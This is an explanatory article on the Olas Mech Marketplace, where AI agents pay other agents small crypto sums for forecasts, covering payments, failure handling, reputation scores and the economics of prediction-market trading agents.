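# Olas Mechs and the Mech Marketplace for payments between AI agents

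## What Mechs are and how the Marketplace came about

A Mech is a software agent that sells AI services to other programs, mostly other agents, for small cryptocurrency payments. "Agent" here means a program that runs for long stretches without supervision and can spend money on its owner's behalf. Mechs are part of Olas, a project that has developed agents for use with cryptocurrencies since 2021. In February 2025, Olas opened the Mech Marketplace, a set of shared programs that pass requests to Mechs, handle the payments and record how each Mech performs.

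Forecasts account for most of the trade. In a sample request from Olas' developer documentation, *Mechs*, the buyer, or requester, sends a question ("Will my favourite football team win this week's match?") and the name of a tool, which is a program that the Mech can run on request. The tool in the sample estimates probabilities and returns four numbers: 0.35 for yes, 0.65 for no, a confidence of 0.85 in that estimate, and a score of 0.75 for how useful the available information was. The question doesn't name the team, so the figures only illustrate the format. Another program can act directly on an answer in this format. If a betting market prices "yes" as an even chance, for example, an agent with this answer has a reason to bet on "no". Such a job typically costs about one US cent, according to RNWY's *Olas Mech Marketplace*, an analysis by an outside company that publishes trust scores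 for AI agents.

### Blockchains, wallets and fees

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in identical copies. They add entries only by a common procedure, so no single company can rewrite the record. A smart contract is a program on that ledger. It can hold money and release it under the rules in its code, but it does nothing until someone calls it, and it cannot browse the web or run a language model. According to Olas, a Mech therefore watches the blockchain for requests, does the work off-chain, on ordinary computers, and delivers the result on-chain.

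To pay or receive money on a blockchain, an agent needs a wallet, which consists of an address on the ledger and a secret key that authorises payments from it. Opening one doesn't require a passport or a bank, which is much of the appeal. "AIs won't have bank accounts," said Don Gossen, head of the payments company Nevermined, in Gnosis Builders' *AI Projects Launch on Gnosis Chain* (2023), a press release that also announced Olas's arrival on that network. Olas agents use a Safe, a kind of wallet that is also a smart contract. Gnosis, the organisation behind Gnosis Chain and an early backer of Olas, describes the Safe as an agent's representation on the blockchain and says it can flexibly manage complex rights, meaning rules about who may do what with the wallet.

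Every transaction also carries a gas fee, which goes to the computers running the network. This fee determines whether a one-cent sale is worthwhile. Gnosis Chain, a blockchain that runs the same kind of programs as Ethereum, charges fractions of a cent. RNWY found that on Base and Polygon, two other networks where Mechs operate, the gas for a job costs more than the job. Gnosis Chain's own currency, xDAI, stays close to one US dollar and covers both gas and purchases, so an agent needs only one currency.

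The project also has its own token, OLAS, whose price floats. Holders use it to vote on the project's affairs, and agent owners can lock it up as a deposit ("staking") to earn more. A requester who pays a Mech in xDAI doesn't need OLAS.

### Olas and Valory

Olas was originally called Autonolas. It began changing its name in mid-2023, when it opened a new website and, as Olas (2023) reported in July, put its token on public sale. Olas counts 149 buyers in that first sale, who received about 1.5% of the tokens. The project formally belongs to a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose token holders make decisions by vote, but one company, Valory, does much of the building. Valory calls itself a "core contributor", although Olas (2023) described it in a June 2023 update as the parent organisation of Autonolas.

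David Minarsch, Valory's chief executive and co-founder, had spent two years at the crypto company Fetch.ai, where his team built an early framework for machine-controlled wallets. He described what followed in *Pearl, prediction markets and the long tail of AI liquidity*, a March 2026 interview with crypto.news. Valory started in 2021 by selling agents to DAOs, but that business, he said, "never sort of really took off". In 2023, after ChatGPT and similar models arrived, the company turned to consumers. It eventually built Pearl, a desktop app for owning and running agents, including some that trade on prediction markets. Prediction-market agents became the Mechs' main customers.

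### The problem Mechs were built for

Suppose such a trading agent needs a probability from a commercial language model and recent news from a paid search service. Ordinarily its owner would open an account with each company, take out a subscription or leave card details, and store an API key for each service. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another, and the key is a secret code that identifies the account to bill.) Someone would also have to write code for each interface, and do so again whenever another company released a better model. The sign-up forms are designed for people, so a program that discovers halfway through a task that it lacks some skill cannot easily fill them in.

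A Mech offers one interface to many such services and charges per request. Requesters get what Olas' product page, *Mech Marketplace*, advertises: "No API keys. Just cryptographic signatures." Whoever runs a Mech still has to enter API keys before starting it, according to the setup instructions in the Olas documentation. The accounts and subscriptions have moved from the buyer to the seller, who can spread their cost over many small sales.

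This saves a lot of trouble for an agent that needs a dozen tools, each only now and then, and for someone who runs an agent at home through Pearl and doesn't want to become a customer of several AI companies. It is less useful for an agent that puts the same kind of question to the same model all day, because its owner could set up one account and stop paying a middleman.

When the Marketplace opened, Minarsch said in CoinDesk's *Olas' Mech Marketplace Enables AI Agents to Hire Each Other for Help* (2025) that "we're not at a point where AI agents can do everything." He said it is better engineering to separate concerns and let different agents specialise, and that once they specialise they need to trade. CoinDesk gave the example of a prediction market, where people buy and sell claims that pay out if a given event happens. An agent may have all the code for placing orders and withdrawing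 funds but depend on another agent for the predictions.

Specialisation does not necessarily lead to trade. Programmers have separated concerns for decades by calling one another's code libraries without paying, and Olas's documentation even compares Mechs to tool libraries without subscriptions. Payment becomes necessary when different people own the parts and each part costs money to run, as language models do. The argument that specialisation leads to trade therefore holds when there are many independent sellers, but it is much weaker if one company supplies both the buying and selling agents.

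Minarsch's opening premise also weakens as general-purpose models improve. By March 2026 he was defending narrow agents on other grounds. He told crypto.news that a product that can do too much causes security problems and confuses its users, most of whom want to press a button and get a consistent result. He complained that a general assistant he had set up to send him a daily report was broken half the time. This argument for reliability would still hold if single agents became much more capable, but it doesn't show that narrow agents should pay one another.

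### From a hackathon to the first Mechs

AI Mechs began as an entry at ETHGlobal Lisbon, a programming contest in May 2023, where it won a prize from The Graph, a service for searching blockchain data (Olas, 2023). Gnosis Chain offered a bounty for AI projects at the same event and asked entrants, on ETHGlobal's event page, not to build "one more pay-for-GPT app". The early Mechs were fairly similar to such an app. Their tools passed prompts to OpenAI's models, made images with Stable Diffusion, turned plain-English instructions into payments, and estimated the probability of events, using either a model's training data alone or a web search as well. Each request cost one cent.

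Mechs stood apart because their customers were agents. Gnosis says that it designed the separation between agents and Mechs with Autonolas so that agents would request and pay for services as well as perform them. Low fees made the scheme affordable. The Autonolas protocol, the contracts in which developers register their agents, went live on Gnosis Chain in early June 2023, and Mechs were in use there by the third quarter.

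Forecasting created demand for Mechs almost immediately. In that same quarter, Olas ran a hackathon around a prediction agent that buys from Mechs. By September, according to Olas, its agents were making most Safe wallet transactions on Gnosis Chain. Olas described this as a cycle in which applications create demand for infrastructure. Olas and its backer Gnosis started the cycle. Olas promoted both the buyers and the sellers, and Gnosis had its own interest in traffic on its chain.

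These first Mechs, which Olas now calls legacy Mechs, each took requests through their own contract. A requester sent its question and one-cent payment directly to that contract, so it needed the address beforehand. The original Mech service eventually had two contracts on Gnosis Chain, one for fixed prices and one for subscriptions, and similar pairs on five other blockchains. A public registry listed the Mechs, and people could browse them on a website called Mech Hub, but agents still relied on what their programmers had written into them to find a seller. Minarsch told CoinDesk that the Marketplace would remove this limitation.

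### What the Marketplace changed

The Marketplace was formally proposed to the DAO as AIP-5 in the last quarter of 2024 and opened to the public on 27 February 2025. It launched days after Pearl and shortly after a $13.8 million funding round. According to the launch announcement (Olas, 2025), the Marketplace had already been serving Olas Predict, the project's own system of forecasting and trading agents.

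The Marketplace added a common layer in front of the Mechs. Each Mech still has its own contract, which the Marketplace creates with little input from the developer. But requests now go to one central contract that routes them to the right Mech, while shared contracts manage the payments and keep Karma, a score of completed and failed deliveries. Unlike separate contracts, this setup allows another Mech to take over a job if the chosen one misses the deadline, and lets a developer reach every Mech on the Marketplace by connecting an agent once. The common layer also gives the protocol a point at which to take a fee, and Olas lists "fee capture" among the benefits.

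It is less clear whether agents can now find sellers for themselves. CoinDesk reported that they could come to the Marketplace and look for whatever they need. The shared contracts make that feasible, because every Mech's tools and record are available in a standard form. But the sample command in the Olas documentation, which a developer runs to try out a new Mech, still includes a preferred Mech's address and the tool's name. Choosing well among sellers is left to the requester's own code, and how much choosing it does depends on who wrote it.

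Olas claims that the Marketplace supplies what was missing for whole economies in which AI agents buy and sell specialised skills without human intervention. It presents forecasting as the first use, with other industries to follow.

The trade press repeated the claim without testing it. SiliconANGLE's *Olas launches decentralized AI marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2025) did note that Lightning Labs, which develops Bitcoin payment software, had released tools in 2023 that let AI chatbots send and receive tiny payments. The idea of machines paying machines was not unique to Olas, though Olas was among the first to use it regularly.

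### The Marketplace since its launch

For its first months, the Marketplace was mainly for programmers. In the third quarter of 2025, Olas added the Mech Marketplace app, a website where businesses and developers can list an agent, browse the record of past jobs and hire a Mech. In *Q3 2025* (2025), Olas pitched the app equally to people who want to earn money from their agents and people who want to use someone else's. According to Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025), support for x402 was added in the fourth quarter. x402 is a standard for paying for a web request when making it.

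Olas retired the legacy Mechs in the first quarter of 2026, leaving the Marketplace as the way to hire a Mech. Olas's *Q1 2026* (2026) credits the legacy Mechs with proving, as early as 2023, that agents could make small cryptocurrency payments to one another. Some of Olas's running totals include requests to the legacy Mechs, while others cover only the Marketplace.

The range of likely customers then narrowed on 5 May 2026, when Valory closed three of Pearl's agents to new users (*A short update on Pearl*, 2026). Polystrat, which trades on the large prediction market Polymarket, had become incompatible with Pearl because of a change to Polymarket's wallets. The investment agent Optimus and the social-media agent Agents.fun had too few users. Omenstrat, which trades on the Gnosis Chain prediction market Omen, stayed open and was to receive further staking rewards. Agents.fun had been the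 example on the Marketplace's product page of an agent that would buy something other than forecasts. It could write posts itself but would hire a Mech to make the pictures.

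## How a request is served, paid for and checked

When an agent asks a Mech whether a football team will win this week's match, as in Olas's sample request, the blockchain records a short entry for the question and another for the answer. The full text of both stays off-chain, where the Mech also produces the forecast.

### From question to answer

Before anything happens on-chain, the requester writes a small file and puts it on IPFS. Olas requires the file to contain the name of the tool ("prediction_request" in the sample), the prompt (the question itself) and a nonce, a number that distinguishes requests with the same wording. IPFS is a network of computers that look files up by their hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. Changing one letter of the question changes the hash, so anyone who fetches the file can confirm that it is the one the requester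 meant.

The requester then sends the Marketplace contract an on-chain transaction with the hash, the address of the Mech it wants and, in most cases, the payment. The blockchain records the hash rather than the prompt, so a long prompt takes up no more room there than a short one. The Marketplace passes the request to the chosen Mech's contract, which adds an event to the blockchain's public log. The Mech runs off-chain on its operator's computer, where it monitors the log, reads the hash, fetches the file from IPFS and runs the tool named in the file.

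Once the tool has returned its estimate, the Mech stores the answer on IPFS and posts its hash to the Marketplace, which is the second on-chain step. The requester, which has also been watching the log, picks up the hash and downloads the file containing the forecast (0.35 for yes in the sample). Olas' *Manual Testing Guide* treats 30 to 120 seconds as a reasonable wait, which is fast enough for a bet on a match later in the week but too slow for an agent that has to react to a moving price.

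Olas supplies client software that carries out these steps, so most requesters don't need to program them. According to Olas' guide to the software, *mech client*, it runs by default in an "agent mode" that registers the sender as an Olas agent with its own Safe wallet. This mode also registers a person who types a question by hand, so a request from a registered agent doesn't prove that a program decided to send it.

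The files are also public, and RNWY points out that anyone can retrieve what a requester asked and what the Mech answered. A trading agent therefore reveals which bets it is considering, and a rival can read the forecast for free soon after the first agent pays for it.

### Paying a Mech

Each Mech's contract declares how it wants to be paid, and the client software detects this and follows the matching procedure.

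| Payment model | Currency | What the requester does | When the money leaves its wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, native | The chain's own currency, such as xDAI | Sends the price with the request | At each request, or earlier as a deposit |
| Fixed price, token | OLAS or USDC, a token worth about one dollar | Approves the token payment, then sends the request | At each request, or earlier as a deposit |
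| Nevermined subscription | xDAI on Gnosis Chain, USDC on Base | Buys credits, then sends requests against them | When it buys the subscription |

A requester can look up the price beforehand by calling maxDeliveryRate, a function in the Mech's contract. For a Mech on a subscription plan, the figure is the most that one request can cost. Olas tells readers to divide the displayed number by 10^8, which would turn a price of one cent in xDAI into 100 million dollars. This must be a mistake for xDAI, because the testing guide counts 10^18 units to one xDAI.

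Paying per request is simplest in xDAI, because the requester sends the payment in the same transaction as the hash. Paying in tokens requires an extra transaction, in which the requester gives a contract permission to take them. A frequent buyer can avoid this by paying a deposit into a contract called BalanceTracker, which keeps a balance for each address and deducts the price of each prepaid request. The deposit must cover at least one request.

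Subscriptions run through Nevermined and allow a Mech to charge different amounts for different jobs. The buyer receives credits and a token that proves the purchase. In the sample purchases in Olas' testing guide, 100 credits cost 0.1 xDAI on Gnosis Chain and 5 USDC on Base, so a job that used one credit would cost a tenth of a cent on Gnosis Chain and five cents on Base. According to the client guide, subscribers get "unlimited requests", which seems inconsistent with a finite number of credits. Setting up a subscription takes two transactions on Gnosis Chain and three on Base, so subscribing makes sense only for a requester that expects to make repeated requests.

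Olas's guides to the balance-tracking contract explain when a buyer's deposit arrives and when a request draws on it, but not when the Mech, as the seller, becomes entitled to the money. That timing determines who bears the loss if no answer arrives.

An earlier design had no separate balance. Gnosisscan, a website for inspecting Gnosis Chain, publishes the source code of a Mech contract, version 1.1.0, that was still active in January 2026. Under that code, the Marketplace forwards the payment with the request to the preferred Mech's contract, so the seller has the money before it does any work. The contract rejects any payment below its minimum price.

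### The off-chain route and x402

A requester can also send its request off-chain. Under the client guide's procedure, it still makes an on-chain deposit first. It then finds the Mech's web address in the operator's on-chain information, sends the question there over HTTP, and receives the answer the same way. The requester doesn't pay gas for the request or wait for the answer to appear on the blockchain. The Mech still sends the result to its contract, and the Marketplace relays it, so the delivery enters the public record.

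The off-chain route is fairly new. A test run log from July 2025, reproduced in Olas' *mech-tools-dev*, shows the client printing the line "Off chain to be implemented". The route probably weakens one of the Marketplace's protections, because other Mechs cannot see a question sent privately to one server and so have no obvious way to step in if that server fails.

x402 could remove the advance deposit as well. Under this standard, a web server responds to an unpaid request with a price, and the client attaches a payment and tries again. The buyer needs a funded wallet but no account, deposit or subscription. When Olas (2025) announced its x402 integration at the end of December, it named Pearl and the Marketplace as the starting points but didn't explain how the integration worked.

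It is unclear how many Mechs a requester can pay through x402. The client guide lists five payment types, none of them x402. QuickNode's *Agent #2607* and *Agent #1983* reproduce two Mechs' entries in ERC-8004, a shared on-chain registry of agents, and both entries mark x402 support as "false". The first of these Mechs joined the registry in February 2026, after the announcement. Olas may have meant that its agents can pay outside services through x402, or that some part of the Marketplace other than these Mechs accepts it.

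### When a Mech fails to answer

Each request names a preferred Mech, called the "priority" Mech in the code, and sets a time limit for its response. If that Mech misses the deadline, other Mechs may take over. For every request, the Marketplace records the preferred Mech, the Mech that delivered, the requester and the length of the response window. The request stays open until a delivering Mech is recorded.

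The version 1.1.0 code on Gnosisscan gives the exact rules on the Mech's side:

- If the preferred Mech delivers, its contract removes the request from its list of pending jobs, adds one to its count of deliveries and passes the answer to the Marketplace.
- If a different Mech delivers, its contract has no record of the request and asks the Marketplace who the requester is. The transaction fails if the Marketplace has no record either. Otherwise the job counts as a delivery by the substitute.
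- If a Mech delivers after another has already done so, its contract stops without recording anything. The late Mech may have paid for a language model and a web search, and gets no credit for the work.
- Only the Marketplace can strike an unanswered request from the preferred Mech's pending list.

The Marketplace has to check the deadline because the Mech's contract does not. Once a Mech belongs to a Marketplace, its contract rejects direct requests, so buyers cannot bypass the shared record. Gnosisscan lists six direct attempts in May and August 2025. Each used about 24,760 units of gas, barely above the 21,000 minimum for any transaction, which suggests that the contract rejected all six.

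Olas advertises this arrangement as "Guaranteed Task Completion", but the rules only allow another Mech to take over a request and don't require any Mech to do so. A substitute has to run the tool that the requester named and accept the price. Finding one is plausible for common tools. The five Mechs in the client guide's sample list all have the same hash for their descriptions, so they publish identical files and offer the same tools. A requester that depends on a tool offered by only one Mech has no such backup.

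The older code is also unfair to the buyer. When the Marketplace removes a request from the pending list, the preferred Mech's contract neither refunds the payment nor forwards it to the substitute. A separate balance-tracking contract makes a fairer rule possible, since the preferred Mech needn't hold the money from the start, but Olas's guides don't explain how a takeover affects the balances. The sum hardly matters for a job that costs a cent, but it would if Mechs began to sell expensive work.

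A failure should also lower the Mech's Karma score. Olas expects Mechs to respond promptly because a high score will win them more requests. That incentive depends on requesters looking at the score, but the client software's command for choosing a Mech ranks them by total deliveries and doesn't show Karma. An old Mech with many failures could therefore appear above a newer one with none.

A request can appear to fail when the client, *Mech Client*, times out while the Mech is still working. The user then has to convert the request's number to hexadecimal and look up the answer on a website. The client's package page calls it a "hacky alpha version" and warns against relying on it in production.

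### What the record can prove

The two hashes show that a particular Mech delivered a particular file in response to a particular request, and that nobody has altered the file since. This is good evidence in a dispute over what the Mech answered, but it doesn't show whether 0.35 was a sensible estimate.

The Mech's contract checks only that the delivered data, which its source code calls an "opaque data-blob", isn't empty before passing it on to the Marketplace. In Olas's template for new tools, an error message takes the same place as an answer. If a tool returned "No prompt has been given" and the Mech posted it, the contract would accept it as a delivery. The contract also doesn't check that a file exists behind the hash, so a dishonest Mech could post a hash and never upload anything.

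The requester also can't tell which model did the work. The answer file in Olas' July 2025 test run has a field for the model's name, but the Mech fills in that field itself. A Mech that advertises a tool based on an expensive model could run a cheaper one and keep the difference. Developers publish the code of their tools under its own hash, so a requester can read what the Mech is supposed to run, but the hash doesn't show that the Mech ran it.

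Forecasts are easier to check than most AI output, because the match eventually takes place. One common measure squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.35 scores 0.42 if the team wins and 0.12 if it doesn't. A single result proves little, since an event with a 35% chance should happen about one time in three. Over hundreds of questions, however, the average score would separate good Mechs from bad ones. Anyone can calculate this average from the public files, but the Marketplace's own score doesn't include it.

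*AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a new blockchain layer for trade between agents, says of Olas that "service invocation and result stay off-chain and unverifiable". The part about invocation is wrong for Mechs, because the request, payment and delivery are all on-chain transactions in the standard procedure. The paper's table comparing its proposal with existing projects also lists Olas as lacking payments for individual interactions, which Mechs have had since 2023. The paper appears to be describing Olas's general framework for running agents, which uses the blockchain mainly as a registry.

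Ruan and Zhang's point about results is stronger. A Mech's answer is stored on IPFS, with only its hash on-chain, and nobody can verify the computation that produced it. But AGNT2, the system they propose, would store its data in much the same way, with a 32-byte hash on-chain and the full content elsewhere. It would improve on the Mech contract by holding the payment until delivery, checking that the file behind the hash can be retrieved, and refunding the buyer after a timeout. Ruan and Zhang have built and tested only parts of AGNT2.

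Even in theory, it wouldn't solve the problem of a bad answer. For services based on language models, Ruan and Zhang rely on damage to the seller's reputation, rate that protection as "low" and leave disputes about quality to later work. They also mention Phala, a network that runs agents inside secure hardware so that outsiders can check the integrity of the computation. A similar system could show that a Mech had used the promised model, but not that its forecast was good.

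### Reputation and the ERC-8004 registry

Buyers who cannot verify the work have to rely on the seller's record, and Karma is a weak guide. Olas says that a high score signals trustworthiness only "under honest participation assumptions". Someone who owns both a requester and a Mech can repeatedly send the Mech easy jobs to build up its record of completed deliveries. This costs the owner only gas and any protocol fee, because the payments go from one of their accounts to another.

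Ruan and Zhang discuss the same attack on their own design. They propose giving more weight to the number of different customers than to the number of jobs, and requiring a deposit for every identity so that fake customers tie up real money. Olas's description of Karma mentions neither measure. According to RNWY, which presents its own trust scores as filling the gap, Karma covers delivery and payment settlement but not the age or legitimacy of the wallets involved.

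ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registries where agents from any project can publish their identities and collect feedback, could provide a second source of feedback on Mechs. Alex Kuperman, a developer at Valory, presented Olas's use of the standard in Buenos Aires in November 2025 under the title "Bringing Visibility to Agents". The registry entry for one Mech, Agent #1983, gives addresses for A2A and MCP, two widely used protocols for connecting AI agents to each other and to tools. Software that wasn't built for Olas could in principle find the Mech there.

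So far there is little feedback. Agent #2607 is a Mech that supplies historical weather probabilities for prediction markets. QuickNode lists five pieces of feedback on it, all sent from one wallet between 6 and 18 March 2026. Two are checks that the agent was running, and both gave it 100. The other three, labelled "oracle-screening", gave it 85, 85 and 60. These look like automated tests rather than the opinions of customers who had used the forecasts. QuickNode's formula still turns them into an overall score of 73 with "medium" confidence, although the agent scored only 20 on the part meant to detect fake identities.

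Another Mech, on Base, had completed 48 jobs for eight clients and received one review, according to RNWY's *Olas Mech #375*. These are only two Mechs, but others probably get few reviews too, because an agent that has paid a cent for a forecast gains nothing by paying gas to review it, and it won't know whether the forecast was right until the event is over. ERC-8004 also provides for third parties to check an agent's work, which it calls validation, but QuickNode's page for the weather Mech lists this as "Coming Soon".

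## How trading agents buy and use forecasts in Olas Predict

The Mechs' main customers are agents that bet on prediction markets. In these markets, a "yes" share pays one dollar if a given event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a "no" share pays one dollar if the event doesn't happen and nothing if it does. A share's price therefore works as a probability, so a "no" price of $0.50 implies a 50% chance that the event won't happen. A trader with good reason to think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying "no", and the purchase pushes the price towards the trader's estimate.

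Few people will do the research for an obscure question. Gnosis had worked on prediction markets since 2015 and found that participation was low outside popular subjects such as politics and sport. A case study by Olas (2024) adds that less than 1% of users on Polymarket, a much larger market, stay active after three months. Gnosis turned to agents to fill the gap. Olas divides the work among four kinds:

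- Market creators open markets and put the first money into them.
- Traders decide what to bet on and supply the stakes.
- Mechs, which Olas calls "prediction brokers" in this role, sell forecasts to the traders.
- Closers report the outcome so that the market can pay out.

The division has a practical basis, since a trader needs capital and a Mech needs access to AI models.

### One market from creation to payout

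Suppose a market creator agent opens a market on Omen about whether a football team will win on Saturday. It deposits its owner's xDAI as initial liquidity, which provides a stock of "yes" and "no" shares so the first trader can buy without waiting for someone to take the other side. The owner can lose some of this money if traders buy the winning shares cheaply.

Omenstrat, the Olas trader for Omen, scans the open markets. By default, it follows only those from one creator's address, according to Valory's *omenstrat-quickstart*, a guide to running the agent. Unless the owner adds other creators, the agent therefore depends on a single party for its questions and the liquidity behind them. Omenstrat sends a market's question to a Mech through the Marketplace, compares the returned probability with the price, and either buys shares or makes no trade.

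After the match, a closer reports the result to Realitio, a contract that accepts answers backed by a deposit, or bond. Anyone who disagrees can post a different answer with twice the bond. Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) describes an agent that does this work. Like the trading agents, it pays a Mech, in this case to evaluate the question, and then submits an answer with a bond of 0.01 xDAI. It also checks answers from addresses that its owner hasn't marked as trusted, and challenges any that differ from the Mech's evaluation. If someone reverses the agent's own answer, it reuses the evaluation it already has.

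The resolver's default settings cap its bond at 0.04 xDAI. If it answers with one cent and an opponent posts two cents on a wrong answer, the resolver can reply with four. If the opponent then posts eight, the resolver drops out, and the wrong answer stands unless someone else challenges it. If the resolver and the traders use similar tools, one mistaken news report could also mislead both, and the market would pay out on the wrong bets.

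Once the result is final, Omenstrat exchanges its winning shares for xDAI. The resolver withdraws the remaining liquidity and sends funds above a set level to its owner.

### Inside a forecasting tool

The simplest tools put the question to a language model and ask for a probability. Olas calls these "offline" tools in its Predict Benchmark, a test of forecasting tools on past questions. They rely on the model's training data, which won't include recent news such as a player's injury this week. An "online" tool first searches the web, downloads the pages it finds and adds their text to the prompt. Other tools use retrieval-augmented generation, selecting only the passages most relevant to the question. Some make an extra call to the model to reason about those passages before it gives an estimate. The tool then extracts the probabilities from the model's reply, and the Mech delivers them.

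Minarsch argues that the extra steps make forecasts more accurate. In CoinDesk's *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading* (2026), he said that prompting an off-the-shelf model alone usually does no better than a coin flip, while prediction tools had reached 70% accuracy or more. His company builds such tools. A fair comparison would need both methods to answer the same questions with the same model.

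The benchmark is meant for such comparisons, but its scores are probably too high. Its questions come from Autocast, a collection ending in 2022, so a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training. Olas warns of this and recommends testing promising tools on live markets. The benchmark is also biased toward questions with more coverage, because it keeps only those with at least five working web sources of 1,000 words or more. That excludes many of the niche questions that Minarsch considers a good opportunity for agents.

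### Choosing among tools

Omenstrat chooses tools largely by their past accuracy. Under the default settings in Valory's guide, it uses the tool with the best record about 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. The random picks sacrifice some accuracy in the short term, but they can reveal that a rarely used tool has improved. Without them, a good tool with a few unlucky early forecasts might never be used again.

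In the third quarter of 2025, Olas introduced a global ranking of tools by accuracy, removed outdated ones and moved its prediction agents to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A shared ranking helps a new agent, which has no results of its own. But Valory warns that if a highly rated tool starts returning invalid answers, an agent may spend a considerable amount of xDAI on them before the tool's rating falls. The agent's owner can exclude the tool manually.

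In Valory's setup, the owner enters the address of a preferred Mech when first running the agent. Mechs therefore face much less competition for Omenstrat's requests, on either price or quality, than the tools they run, which compete on accuracy.

### A worked trade

Suppose a "no" share costs $0.50 and the Mech's forecast gives "no" a probability of 0.65. One dollar buys two shares, which pay two dollars if the team doesn't win. The expected payout is 2 × $0.65 = $1.30, so the expected profit is 30 cents before fees and price movement. The forecast costs one cent, and Valory's settings allow about another cent for trading costs, which leaves about 28 cents.

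Omenstrat's optional variable-size strategy permits bets as low as 0.025 xDAI. At the same market price and probability, a bet that small has an expected profit of 0.75 cents, which is less than the price of the forecast. The agent would have to stake about seven cents to cover both costs. The strategy also allows bets when the forecast is only three percentage points above the market price. With a forecast of 0.53 and a market price of 0.50, the expected profit is six cents per dollar staked, so the agent has to stake at least 33 cents to cover both costs.

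The agent also pays for forecasts that don't lead to a bet, so a forecast is worth its one-cent price only if it has a reasonable chance of changing what the agent does. If one forecast in ten leads to a one-dollar bet like the one above, the ten forecasts cost ten cents and the bet earns 29 cents after trading costs. If only one in forty does, the forecasts cost 40 cents, which is more than the bet earns.

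Price movement reduces the profit further when several agents buy the same forecast. Omen's pools keep the number of "yes" shares multiplied by the number of "no" shares constant, apart from fees. Suppose the pool starts with ten of each, and four agents in turn spend one dollar on "no", all relying on a probability of 0.65:

| Agent | "No" shares for one dollar | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.91 | $1.24 |
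| Second | 1.76 | $1.14 |
| Third | 1.64 | $1.07 |
| Fourth | 1.55 | $1.01 |

The fourth agent's expected profit is below one cent, which doesn't cover the price of the forecast. A larger pool would let more buyers profit, but its owner would risk more money.

These calculations assume that the forecast 0.65 chance of "no" is right. If the true chance is 0.52, the original two shares have an expected payout of 1.04 dollars, and the expected profit after costs falls to two cents. If it is 0.45, the expected payout is 90 cents, and the agent loses an average of 12 cents after costs. Such errors are more likely among the forecasts an agent acts on than among all those it buys, because it bets when the forecast differs from the price, and a large difference may come from an error in either one.

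Overconfidence does more damage when the agent also uses the forecast to size its bet. The variable-size strategy uses the Kelly criterion, which gives the fraction of a bettor's funds that maximises long-run growth. For a share with price *c* and probability *p*, that fraction is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), or 30% in this example. If the true probability is 0.55, the right fraction is only 10%. Repeatedly staking 30% would shrink the agent's funds by about 1.6% per bet over the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected profit. Omenstrat uses fixed-size bets by default, and a cap of 2 xDAI per bet limits the damage for owners who choose Kelly.

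### Accuracy and profit

Omenstrat's predictions averaged 68% accuracy over the 30 days to 14 June 2026, according to Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026). Accuracy is the share of predictions that matched the markets' final results, so it depends on the closers reporting those results correctly.

Olas has published higher figures for other groups and periods. It reported 79% for Olas Predict in November 2024 and up to about 74% for selected traders in the last quarter of 2025. These figures don't establish that forecasting got worse, because the questions may have become harder. The 74% figure also describes a selection of successful agents. A trader whose true accuracy is 68% would get at least 74 of 100 independent bets right about one time in eight, so a population of several hundred traders should include many such results by luck alone.

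Even a reliable accuracy of 68% doesn't guarantee a profit. A trader that pays an average of 0.70 per share, and buys the same number of shares each time, must win 70% of its bets to break even. At 68%, each share returns 0.68 on average, so the trader loses about 3% of its stake before fees. With the same accuracy, it would earn about 13% at an average price of 0.60. A trader that wins only 40% of its bets would earn about 33% if it paid an average of 0.30.

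High accuracy can also result from the choice of bets. Omenstrat's Kelly settings include a minimum forecast probability of 0.5, so the agent in effect bets only on outcomes that the Mech rates at least as likely as not. It would skip a share priced at 0.10 with a forecast of 0.20, even though the expected payout is twice the price. Bets on favourites win often, but shares in favourites usually cost more.

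One Polymarket account lost money despite winning most of its trades. Accrue's *olas-atatakai*, a page of trading statistics from early March 2026, lists a win rate of 66.3% over 107 trades and a return of −3.1%, a loss of six dollars. The account's name suggests that it belongs to an Olas agent but doesn't prove it.

A better test is whether an agent's probabilities are more accurate than the market's prices. *Phil the self-improving trader*, an experiment in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code bets a simulated 1,000 dollars on Polymarket, compares the squared error of each forecast with that of the price the agent paid. In the worked trade, the market's price of 0.50 has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the result. The Mech's forecast has a smaller error if the team doesn't win (0.12) and a larger one if it does (0.42). An average over many such pairs would show whether the Mech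 supplied information that the market lacked, which Olas's 68% cannot show because it leaves out the prices.

### Polystrat and the Mechs

Olas extended its trading agents to Polymarket with Polystrat on 9 February 2026. Polystrat filters markets by liquidity and time to close, and Minarsch told crypto.news that it focuses on political and geopolitical questions that usually close within four or five days. Users can choose fixed-size bets or a strategy based on the Kelly criterion, which Olas' *Polystrat or OpenClaw* (2026) labels "Risky". The Kelly strategy was the default at launch, according to Olas' *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026), so an overconfident forecast could affect the size of a new user's bets as well as their direction.

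Olas reported that Polystrat agents had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets by 3 April. That is about eight trades per market, which suggests that many agents were betting on the same questions. Minarsch put their accuracy at 56% to 69% in late March, when the agents as a group were not yet breaking even.

Polystrat probably buys forecasts from Mechs, but the evidence is indirect. Minarsch said that Polystrat learns over time which prediction tools to use, much as Omenstrat does. Olas also lists both traders as part of the Olas Predict economy, in which Mechs do the research. The timing fits too, since RNWY's *bircam-nelwim93 by Olas* describes a prediction Mech that joined the agent registry on Polygon, the blockchain Polymarket uses, six days before Polystrat's launch. QuickNode's *Agent #324* shows an Olas agent for trading on Polymarket in the same registry.

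None of this shows a Polystrat agent paying a Mech, and Olas's two articles about Polystrat don't mention Mechs. Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) lists x402 among the upgrades to Omenstrat, another Olas trader, as a way to reach language models and outside services without API keys. If Polystrat has the same feature, it could run a prediction tool itself and pay for the model directly. Checking Polygon for payments from Polystrat wallets to Mech contracts would settle whether Polystrat buys from Mechs. Until someone does, Polystrat's trades are weak evidence of demand for Mechs.

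## Whether this is an early machine-to-machine economy

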